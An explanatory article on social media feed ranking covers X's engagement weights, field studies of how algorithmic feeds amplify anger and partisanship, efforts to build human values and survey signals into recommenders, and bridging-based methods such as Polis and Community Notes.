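# Bridging-based ranking and field trials of prosocial feed algorithms

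## How does a social media feed choose posts, and why change it?

Bridging-based ranking orders the posts in a social media feed to favor those likely to build understanding or trust across a divide, usually a political one. It is one kind of prosocial ranking, which is any ordering of posts that aims to improve relations between people or groups. Most large platforms instead use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by predicted reactions such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. Critics object that the posts most likely to draw a reaction often set people against each other. Much of the work on alternatives comes from researchers at or working with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports their largest test, which tried five prosocial feeds on users of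 Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election.

### From thousands of posts to one screen

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees. X, called Twitter until July 2023, is a convenient example because it has published its code and the numbers that govern it. It did so first in 2023 and more fully on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

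When someone opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts. Twitter's engineers called this step "candidate sourcing" at the time of an earlier code release (Fortune, 2023). X collects a few thousand posts per request, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August 2026 code. Some come from accounts the person follows, and others come from strangers. The system picks the strangers' posts by matching them against the person's past reactions.

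A machine-learning model then scores every candidate. It makes about sixty separate predictions for each post, most of them probabilities: that this particular person will like it, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it. The system combines the predictions by multiplying each one by a fixed weight and adding up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of a reaction, and each w is that reaction's weight, which is negative for unwelcome reactions such as reports. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but the company sets the weights. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, described the same weighted sum in Twitter's earlier code and called it the standard design on most major platforms.

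Suppose either of two posts could appear at the top of one person's feed. One is a landscape photograph from an account the person follows, and the other is a stranger's post mocking the party the person votes for. The weights below are X's from August 2026, and the probabilities are illustrative.

| Predicted reaction | Weight | Photograph: probability | Photograph: points | Political jab: probability | Political jab: points |
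|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.4% | 0.080 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.04% | −0.094 |
| **Score** | | | **0.188** | | **0.306** |

The jab scores higher, although this person is five times as likely to like the photograph and forty times as likely to report the jab. Almost all of its lead comes from the expected reply, and a furious reply adds as much to the sum as a friendly one.

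Each weight multiplies the chance that one viewer will react to a post, not the number of people who have already reacted. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, as some users concluded. The weight on reports is so large because reports are rare, and a small weight would never affect the order of posts.

After computing the sum, X adjusts the scores. It cuts a stranger's post to 75% of its score, which would lower the jab to 0.230 and still leave it ahead. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so that one prolific account cannot fill the screen. X also ranks posts lower if they closely resemble each other. Fifty posts remain, safety filters may remove a few more, and about 35 reach the reader with advertisements between them.

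X often changes the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of a later release, Mick puts the weight of a like at 0.708. Researchers can't tell from the weights alone what appears in someone's feed, because that also depends on the model's predictions and the private data behind them. They have to look at actual feeds.

### Measuring hostility between parties

Most of the research on feeds and politics concerns affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. It differs from disagreement about policy, since two people can want the same tax rate and still despise each other's party. Stray and colleagues accept that conflict is a normal part of democracy, but they worry about it hardening into loyalty to one side and hostility to the other, which they link to lower social trust and weaker support for democratic norms.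 They acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence connecting this hardened form to political violence or to support for undemocratic behaviour.

The usual measure is the feeling thermometer, a survey question in which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees. In the United States, the average gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades.

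Studies in this field rarely report results only in degrees, because they also measure things that have no natural unit, such as anger. They use the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much people differ on an outcome. Suppose the average thermometer gap is 50 degrees and about two-thirds of people fall between 30 and 70. The SD is then roughly 20 degrees, and a feed that narrowed the average gap by 2 degrees would have an effect of 0.1 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person at the exact middle of the population past about 4 in every 100 others, and an effect of 0.5 SD would move them past about 19. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.8 SD is a large one, though a small effect may still matter on a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

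### What Twitter's ranking added

A feed may be full of anger because of how it ranks posts or because its user follows angry accounts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) set out to separate these two causes in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They preregistered the study, publicly recording their hypotheses and methods before they had results.

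In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online work platform. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, while an overlay hid those tweets from view. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then judged the roughly twenty tweets in random order. They rated the emotions the author expressed and the emotions they felt, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like this one. For political tweets they also rated the slant, any hostility towards the author's opponents, and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side.

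The chronological feed contains only posts from accounts people chose to follow, so any difference between the two feeds comes from the ranking. The table gives the difference in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning more in the engagement-based feed.

| Outcome | Difference from the chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
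| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side in political tweets | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

In the engagement-based feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Engagement-based ranking made the political tweets people saw angrier, but about half of those in the chronological feed were already angry, and they came from accounts people had chosen to follow. The team also had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, label the tweets, and its labels showed the same overall pattern as the readers' own.

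Tweets from a reader's political opponents made up 16% of the political content in the engagement-based feed, compared with 11% in the chronological feed. Yet readers came away thinking worse of their opponents, which suggests that seeing more posts from the other side does little good when those posts are hostile.

The last two rows of the table are relevant to the standard defence of engagement-based ranking, that it gives people what they want. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. But when asked directly, participants barely preferred the algorithm's selection overall, and they preferred the chronological one for political tweets. In economists' terms, people's revealed preference (time spent) differed from their stated preference (survey answers).

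An obvious remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the tweets they had, scoring each one 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then keeping the top ten. The resulting feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based one. But nearly all of the political improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers' feelings about each side did not differ significantly between the feeds.

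The results improved when the researchers changed the rule slightly, so that if a participant wanted several tweets equally, those without hostility to the other side ranked first. This greatly reduced hostile content without tilting the feed further towards the reader's own side. The simulation was exploratory and had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. Even so, it is an early sign that a feed meant to reduce hostility may need that aim written into its ranking, because asking individuals what they like may not be enough.

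The audit captured single moments in 2023, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. It measured how people felt right after reading a tweet, but not whether the feeling lasted. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on affective polarization.

### Replies and values on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, published on 17 August 2026, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied a related question about X after its change of name and owner. They collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 and gave them a standard questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. They then used a language model to label the values each post expressed, and worked out which values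 made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed.

The researchers compared people's values with those in their feeds using rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the values in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one list reverses the other. The values in posts from followed accounts correlated moderately with people's own values (0.30), while the values the algorithm amplified had a slight negative correlation with them (−0.15). This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a second, preregistered round, it stayed near −0.20 for Democrats but was slightly positive for Republicans, so the evidence for a negative correlation is much firmer for Democrats.

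Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted far less well and, among Democrats, ran slightly against their values. Replies were only 6.8% of reactions, but Twitter's 2023 code had weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A person who argued with an infuriating post would therefore receive more posts like it. This account is plausible and fits the worked example above, but the evidence for it is thin. The data on individual behaviour cover 961 reactions from 149 people, including about 65 replies, and the researchers call for an experiment to test the cause.

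X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, partly conceded the point. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait". Bier added that a recent 15-fold boost for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but gave no data. The change looks smaller in the published code. For original posts between people who follow each other, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, quadrupling it. If the photograph in the example had come from such a friend, its score would have risen from 0.188 to 0.338, enough to rank above the jab. Between strangers, a predicted reply still has ten times the weight of a like.

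Epstein's team has built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by the values users state. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become echo chambers themselves. Milli and colleagues found much the same problem with stated preferences. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) lists other remedies the researchers suggest, including algorithms that look for values shared across a divide.

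### Why an AI centre studies feeds

CHAI works on how to build AI systems that pursue what people actually want. This is hard because designers must give a system a measurable target, which seldom matches exactly what they care about. Social media feeds, which billions of people use every day, already have this problem. Vendrov and Nixon argued early on, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, that the most popular recommenders optimise what is easy to measure, such as clicks and time spent. CHAI funded the Milli audit, and its main researcher on feeds is Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the centre who is a computer scientist and former journalist. Stray also thinks feeds matter because AI systems increasingly mediate people's dealings with one another and could make their conflicts destructive. Stray's aim is to keep conflict constructive rather than to abolish it.

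The main steps so far:

- **June 2021.** Stray joins the centre as a visiting scholar to study how feeds affect well-being, as CHAI (2021) announced.
- **July 2022.** Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) publish *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a catalogue of the values a feed might serve.
- **February to March 2023.** Milli and colleagues collect their data, and a few weeks later Twitter releases its ranking code and weights.
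- **September 2024 to February 2025.** The Prosocial Ranking Challenge runs on three platforms.
- **2025.** The Milli audit appears in the journal *PNAS Nexus*.
- **February 2026.** *Nature* publishes an experiment on nearly 5,000 X users, covered in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Seven weeks on the algorithmic feed moved some opinions to the right, though Stray and colleagues note that affective polarization did not change.
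- **August 2026.** X publishes its current weights, and the study by Epstein and colleagues comes out four days later.

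## What does it mean to build human values into a recommender?

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, the catalogue of values by Stray and 20 co-authors, sets out the agenda behind prosocial feeds. A journal of the Association for Computing Machinery later published it. Eight authors worked at Meta, Google, Spotify or the BBC, and the others came from universities and non-profit groups. The team's expertise included recommender systems, law, journalism and psychology.

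Stray and colleagues define values as what people consider important in life. They write about values rather than harms because avoiding harm doesn't determine what a feed should show. A news app that removes every false story still has to rank thousands of true ones, so its designers need some idea of what a good selection would be.

### Thirty-one values

The authors combined four existing lists, including a survey of AI ethics policies and the BBC's research with its users, and added ideas from virtue ethics, the feminist ethic of care and African philosophy. About 40 people from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit network of companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups, then rated and discussed the draft. The final list has 31 values, with examples of how to measure each one and how a design might serve it. Five of them show the range:

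| Value | Example measure | Example design |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Agreement with "I feel in control of my news feed" | Settings that change the ranking |
| Knowledge | Quizzes about the news | News recommenders |
| Connection | Survey questions about support from friends | Suggesting people and groups with similar interests |
| Tolerance and constructive discourse | Measures of political polarization | Selecting civil conversations |
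| Progress | The UN Human Development Index | None known |

Some of these are much closer to practical use than others. Next week, a platform could ask its users whether they feel in control, but no test of a new feed will noticeably change a country's Human Development Index.

Values also conflict. Suppose a platform can infer that someone has an eating disorder, and that person asks for more diet videos. Respecting their control over the feed may damage their health. The paper raises this as an ethical question but does not answer it.

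### From a value to a rule

The authors draw on their experience inside companies to describe how a team might build one value into a product. Their example is a news app whose designers want readers to understand several political perspectives.

1. **Look for side effects.** Some people react to opposing views by hardening their own, so the team studies earlier attempts and tries the idea on users.
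2. **Define a measure.** Human raters judge whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives. A model then learns to predict their judgements.
3. **Compare designs.** The team could place related articles from other viewpoints under each story, or it could change the ranking.
4. **Build the chosen one.** Diversity belongs to a set of articles, so the system has to score whole lists, which costs more than scoring articles one by one.
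5. **Test it and argue for it.** The team runs an A/B test, an experiment that randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one. If engagement falls, colleagues negotiate over whether the extra diversity is worth the loss.
6. **Set a guardrail.** The company fixes the largest fall in the diversity score that any later change may cause.
7. **Keep checking.** New ratings show whether the model still matches human judgement, and surveys show whether readers have actually become more tolerant.

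The idea of diversity in step 2 comes from Stray's *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (2022), which treats disagreement as useful when it is ultimately constructive. This changes what the team measures, because a feed could score high on plain diversity by showing insults from both parties, but raters looking for constructive contributions would mark it down.

Stray and colleagues' table of values includes three possible designs from that paper: show a wider range of views, select civil conversations, or optimise a measure of polarization directly. The first two are practical because software can score posts before anyone sees them. But both depend on such posts improving how people feel about each other, and the evidence for that is mixed. The third targets the outcome itself, which a platform could track with the feeling thermometer. Thermometer answers come from few people and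 may take months to change, so they are easier to use for judging a finished feed than for ranking the next post.

A company's managers can remove its guardrails, so the paper also discusses outside pressure. One option is independent audits, and another is public change logs, in which a platform would record each change to its ranking, the reason for it and the data behind it. The paper also examines the European Union's Digital Services Act, then a draft, which required the largest platforms to assess and reduce certain risks every year. It also required platforms to disclose the "main parameters" of their recommenders, but the paper points out that nobody could say what those were in a system with hundreds of interacting parts. Even with a clear measure, a regulator would have to decide what score is acceptable.

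The authors close with eight open problems:

- agreeing on a process for choosing values and settling conflicts between them;
- finding better measures, since scales from social science may not suit a feed;
- designing controls that people want to use;
- collecting feedback other than behaviour, mainly by asking people;
- optimising for results that take months to appear;
- working out cause and effect, such as whether social media makes people depressed or depressed people use it more;
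- giving outside researchers access to platforms while protecting privacy and trade secrets;
- helping lawmakers and engineers, who describe recommenders in different terms, to understand each other.

### Signals other than engagement

Companies publish little about how they tackle these problems. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop held to gather what company staff had learned. The 18 participants came from large platforms, universities and a research institute. A journal published the work in 2025 as *Ranking by Engagement and Non-Engagement Signals*. The paper cites public evidence for its conclusions where possible, but some rely on claims from unnamed platforms.

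**Surveys** ask people directly about a post, for example whether it was worth their time. Platforms show them to a random sample of users, which keeps the most active people from dominating the results and makes the results harder to manipulate. Answers depend heavily on wording, and people respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. On five-point scales most answers are 4 or 5, so YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three grades of praise in between.

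**Predicted survey answers** extend this to posts that nobody has rated. A model learns from existing survey answers, then estimates how each user would answer about each new post. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they used surveys this way, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a policy centre at Georgetown University, found survey signals "far from pervasive". Platforms that sent people to a workshop on the subject were probably more interested in it than most.

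**Content classifiers** are models that score a post for an attribute such as insult, clickbait or political content. They can score a post before anyone has reacted to it. They usually learn from examples labelled by people, who often disagree. They can also miss context. Stray and colleagues mention the caption "love the way you smell today", which means one thing over a picture of a rose and another over a picture of a skunk.

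**User controls** include muting a topic or asking for fewer posts of some kind. Few people use them. When Meta let users hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. Even rarely used controls can still provide useful data. Facebook trained a model on negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, to predict what people would dislike. This improved answers to the "worth your time" survey by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

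**Expert ratings** draw on professional judgement. Google pays raters to assess search results, and editors at Sweden's public broadcaster score each story for importance, public service value and how long it will stay relevant. This suits a newsroom, but no team of editors could read everything posted on a social network.

### How a predicted answer changes the order

The simplest way to use a predicted survey answer is to treat it as one more term in the weighted sum:

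new score = engagement score + w × p

Here p is the predicted chance that a person would call the post worth their time, and w is the weight the company gives to that answer. Take the landscape photograph and the political jab from the earlier example, before any adjustment for strangers' posts. Suppose the model predicts an 80% chance of a "yes" for the photograph and 30% for the jab, and the company sets w at 0.3.

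| Post | Engagement score | Predicted "yes" | Survey points | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.188 | 80% | 0.240 | **0.428** |
| Political jab | 0.306 | 30% | 0.090 | **0.396** |

The photograph now ranks first. The jab had led by 0.118 points, and the predictions for the two posts differ by 0.5, so the order changes at any weight above 0.236. At a weight of 0.2, this reader would still see the jab first, even though the company could truthfully say that it ranks by what people find worthwhile.

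Meta's researchers use a more cautious rule, which Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Retentive Relevance*. Their system adds a fixed bonus when the predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 0.76. Below 0.38 it subtracts a penalty that grows as the prediction falls, and in between it leaves the score alone:

- if p > 0.76, new score = old score + α
- if p < 0.38, new score = old score − β × (0.38 − p)

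With illustrative values of 0.1 for α and 0.5 for β, the photograph would rise to 0.288 and the jab would fall to 0.266. This also changes their order, but a post with a middling prediction would keep its place.

Real predictions are rarely as far apart as 80% and 30%. One platform told Cunningham's workshop that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers. If half of all answers were favourable, well-calibrated predictions of that quality would mostly fall between 40% and 60%. They would often be wrong about a single post but could still improve a feed on average over thousands of posts.

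### Do people keep coming back?

Platforms will adopt these signals more readily if the signals improve retention, meaning that people keep using the service. Engagement-based ranking is hard to beat on this measure. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, the time those users spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. But platforms have other options, and Iyer and Arnao (2025), writing for an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, call the choice between today's default feeds and chronological ones a false one.

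The best evidence concerns quality scores, which rate a post the same way for every viewer. Facebook switched off some of these scores, including the ones that pushed down clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active than they were. YouTube saw a similar pattern when it ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than the comparison group's.

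Most industry tests last two weeks or less, too short to reveal such a reversal. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second workshop, where 26 experts broadly agreed that short tests usually point in the right direction. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But the experts named changes to content quality signals as one of the few exceptions. A company that relies on short tests may therefore reject the changes that Stray and colleagues recommend.

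The case for surveys is weaker. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but the team knew of no clear public evidence for this. Since then, Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) has described a model that predicts how well a short video matches a person's interests. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. Meta said retention also improved but gave no figure.

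Bakhshi and colleagues tested their rule for 14 days. It raised sessions per user by 0.03%, or three extra sessions in every 10,000, with a margin of error almost as large as the effect. Quality improved more, with reports of bad content falling by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%.

In that study, researchers asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model that predicted whether someone would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Answers to "Was this video worth your time?" didn't improve the predictions, and neither did answers about whether posts matched people's interests. But Meta reports better retention from ranking by matching interests, so a signal that doesn't improve predictions may still be useful. A company that picks survey questions because they predict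 retention may end up with another measure of retention, and learn little about whether people think their time was well spent.

Effects on life outside the app are even harder to detect. Participants in Cunningham's workshop reported that ranking changes typically move well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. A simple experiment comparing two equal groups would need about 6,300 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD. Such experiments also miss changes in what publishers produce when the ranking changes, so a null result doesn't show that feeds have no influence on society. It is also unclear how long a trial should last. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), written by the team behind one news recommender, reports finding little or no published work on how long a change takes to affect people's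 experience.

### Whose values count?

Every feed combines the wishes of many people, a problem economists study as social choice. The basic method is to score how good each outcome is for each person, then choose the outcome with the highest total. Suppose 90 people each gain 1 point from a post mocking a minority, and the 10 people it mocks each lose 8. The total is +10, so a platform that maximizes the total will show the post, while one that gives priority to whoever is worst off will hide it.

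No calculation can choose between those two rules. Stray and colleagues accept this, and say that designers can't avoid moral choices by putting the decision to a vote. Somebody still has to decide what people vote on, whose votes count and which rights no majority may override. The numbers are also uncertain, because people may be misinformed or addicted, or may have learned to expect little.

The list of 31 values has the same difficulty. Experts compiled it, and the 40 or so people who commented on it belonged to organisations with a professional interest in recommenders. The authors don't present it as universal. They suggest panels of users and citizens' assemblies as alternatives. They also cite a project that matched surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks, in which the people affected helped to write the ranking formula. They concede that these methods are not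 well developed, and a food donation scheme has far fewer competing interests than a national political feed.

Surveys don't solve the problem, because the company still writes the questions that users answer. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey made it look as though users had chosen something the company had largely decided already. Reducing misinformation may well have been right, but the company could have defended that aim openly.

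### When a measure becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it to make important decisions. For example, exam results become a less reliable measure of what pupils know once teachers start teaching to the test. YouTube had a version of this problem with clicks. In 2012 it stopped maximising clicks alone and began to count viewing time as well. Clicks then fell for a while, but retention rose in the long run. Time is an imperfect measure too. Older people may read more slowly, so a system that treats reading time as satisfaction could overestimate how much they enjoy what they see.

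Platforms can mislead themselves without being dishonest. A participant in the second workshop gave Sigerson and colleagues the example of a company that finds that people who are active on day 7 are often still active on day 60. The company starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but the people who open the app because of a notification differ from those who used to come back unprompted, so activity on day 7 no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before.

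Users also exploit measures. Some people on Twitter have reported posts or accounts to help themselves or a cause, and some platforms now limit how much such reports can affect the ranking. Random surveys are safer because nobody can choose which post to be asked about. But a model that predicts the survey answers relies partly on clicks, likes and other behaviour, so anyone who manipulates those may shift its predictions.

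Stray and colleagues therefore want platforms to keep comparing their models' predictions with new survey answers, which would show when a model had drifted away from what people say. This wouldn't show whether the company was asking the right question, so they also recommend qualitative research, including long-term observation of what it means to users when a feed encourages them to be more tolerant.

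## How can an algorithm find posts that divided groups both value?

Milli and colleagues found in their simulation that a feed that gives people the posts they ask for can still be full of attacks on the other side. Bridging-based ranking instead scores each post by how people who usually disagree respond to it. A platform can count approval within known groups, infer the divide from past votes, or predict the response from the post's text.

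### Origins of the idea

Aviv Ovadya, then a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, named the approach in *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022) and defined it as ranking that rewards behaviour that bridges divides. For example, it might promote posts that lead to positive interactions across diverse audiences, even on a divisive topic.

Ovadya is concerned more with what people produce than with what they read. Attention can turn into money, power and status, so a ranking system rewards politicians and journalists for producing whatever it promotes. Chronological feeds aren't neutral either, because they reward whoever posts most. Letting users choose their own ranking might help readers, but Ovadya expects it to do little to change writers' incentives. Bridging also doesn't mean filling a feed with posts from the other side, which some research suggests can increase polarization.

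Bridging-based ranking was in use before it had that name. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) trace the first working version to YourView, an Australian policy forum, in 2012. YourView gave each participant a credibility score, which rose when their comments won support from people who disagreed with them on the issue. Support from credible opponents counted for more. Polis, a tool for public consultations, and Birdwatch, Twitter's experiment in crowdsourced fact-checking, developed similar ideas independently.

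In 2023 Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, a researcher at King's College London, brought these systems into one framework. They describe ranking as a way of allocating attention. A feed has limited slots and its readers have limited attention, so promoting one post means demoting another, whatever the ranking rule. They define a system as bridging to the extent that its choices increase understanding and trust across divides, which leaves room for productive conflict as well as cooperation. Bridging is therefore a matter of degree, and the same feed could be bridging or polarizing depending on how much weight its owner gives to one term in the scoring formula.

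A platform can't observe that effect before it shows a post, so it needs a signal that stands in for it. Ovadya and Thorburn consider three patterns in people's responses:

- **Diverse approval:** people who would normally disagree both approve of a post.
- **Response bimodality:** ratings pile up at the two extremes, which marks a post as divisive.
- **Exposure diversity:** people see sources that they don't usually see.

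Most bridging systems use diverse approval, which ranks a post higher when people from opposing groups both respond well to it. This approval is only a proxy for better relations between the groups, because both sides may like a puppy video without thinking any better of each other. Another approach, exposure diversity, shows people more posts from the other side. Some researchers doubt that it works, and the Milli audit supports them.

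### Counting approval within each group

If a platform already knows which group each person belongs to, it can work out the share of each group that approves of a post and combine the shares. Two common rules are:

minimum score = the smallest of a₁, a₂, …, aₖ

product score = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₖ

Here a₁ is the approval rate in group 1, a₂ the rate in group 2, and so on for k groups. Konya and colleagues call the first rule max-min agreement because the top post is the one whose lowest approval rate across the groups is highest.

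Suppose 800 people in group 1 and 200 people in group 2 see the same two posts. Post A is a partisan jab that 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 like, while 55% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 like post B.

| Rule | Post A | Post B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likes | 720 + 20 = 740 | 440 + 100 = 540 | A |
| Average of the two rates | 0.50 | 0.525 | B |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 | B |
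| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.50 | B |

Post A gets more raw likes because group 1 is four times as large. The other three rules don't depend on group size, but they differ in how heavily they penalise a post that one group likes much more than the other. The two posts have almost the same average rate, but B's product is three times A's and its minimum is five times A's.

The minimum and the product can also rank posts differently. If a post C had the support of 80% of group 1 and 45% of group 2, its minimum of 0.45 would put it behind B, but its product of 0.36 would put it ahead, because only the product reflects the extra support in group 1. The minimum is better for a platform that wants to protect the least satisfied group whatever the loss elsewhere, and the product is better for one that will accept a small loss in that group for a large gain elsewhere.

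*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) offers a formula that can be set anywhere between overall popularity and the strict minimum. It takes a weighted average of the groups' approval rates, with this weight for each group:

weight = e^(α × (lowest rate − this group's rate)) × (group size)^β

With α at 0 and β at 1, the result is overall approval, which is 0.74 for post A and 0.54 for post B. With β at 0, raising α gives more weight to the least satisfied group. At α = 2, post A scores 0.23 and post B scores 0.52. At very high values of α, each post's score approaches the approval of its least satisfied group.

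### How Polis forms the groups

Polis doesn't need to know anyone's party, because it finds groups in the votes themselves. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the process:

1. **Voting.** Participants write short statements on a topic and vote on other people's statements, one at a time. They can agree, disagree or pass.
2. **Building a grid.** The software gives each person a row and each statement a column. It records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and fills each gap with the statement's average vote. It leaves out people who have voted on fewer than seven statements.
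3. **Drawing a map.** Principal components analysis, a standard way to summarise many columns in a few, reduces the grid to two dimensions. People with similar votes sit close together on the resulting map.
4. **Finding groups.** A clustering algorithm divides the map into two, three, four and five groups in turn, and the software keeps the number that gives the tightest and best separated groups.
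5. **Scoring.** For each statement, the software multiplies the groups' agreement rates. Small and colleagues call the result group-aware consensus.

A rate based on very few votes is unreliable, so Polis adjusts it before multiplying:

estimated rate = (agreements + 1) ÷ (votes + 2)

A group with no votes on a statement gets an estimate of 0.5. One agreement out of one vote gives 0.67 rather than 1, and 100 out of 100 gives 0.99.

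*Group Informed Consensus*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, explains that one small group united against a statement can keep its score low even if every other group supports it. The score is the product of the groups' agreement rates, so rates of 90%, 90% and 5% give 0.04, while 70% in all three groups gives 0.34. The non-profit intends this as protection against the tyranny of the majority. It also warns that scores can vary a lot with how the software draws the groups. A faction placed in the same group as a larger one can no longer keep a statement's score low on its own.

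Polis has supported national debates in Taiwan on how to regulate Uber and Airbnb. The method suits those debates better than it suits a social media feed, because participants discuss one topic and vote on many of the same statements. The software also chooses statements partly to reveal where people stand. If an engagement-based feed shows a partisan post only to the few opponents who might enjoy it, the approval rate among opponents will be misleadingly high.

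Organisers can also set the groups in advance. Between April and July 2024, Konya and colleagues worked with more than 100 peacebuilders: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Participants wrote statements and voted on a sample of them, and software estimated the missing votes. The researchers chose statements that had high support even in the least supportive group, used a language model to condense them, and put the results to a final vote. At least 84% of participants on every side supported each final statement. That is impressive during a war, but the participants had already chosen to work for peace, and the study had no comparison group.

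The project also showed a weakness of scoring by the minimum. When organisers divide people by age, gender and religiosity as well as by side, a low estimate in one subgroup can give a low score to a statement that bridges the main conflict. The team therefore added statements chosen by a second method, the one Community Notes uses.

### How Community Notes separates quality from viewpoint

Twitter began Birdwatch as a pilot in January 2021, and X now runs it as Community Notes. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An early version required 84% of a note's ratings to be favourable, a threshold that a coordinated group could reach on its own.

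Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced that rule with matrix factorization, a technique that film services use to predict what each customer will like. The model predicts every rating, with 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful, from four terms:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the overall mean, or how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater intercept, which is higher for lenient raters.
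- iₙ is the note intercept, the approval that nothing else in the formula explains.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the rater factor and the note factor, which place the rater and the note on a single axis of opinion.

The product of a rater's factor and a note's factor raises the predicted rating when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. A film service would use this product to recommend films that match a customer's taste. Community Notes instead judges a note by its intercept, which excludes the effect of that match.

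The software learns all these numbers from the ratings alone. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, nobody labels raters as liberal or conservative, and the axis is whatever best accounts for differences in how people vote. Its direction is arbitrary, so a positive factor doesn't stand for any particular party.

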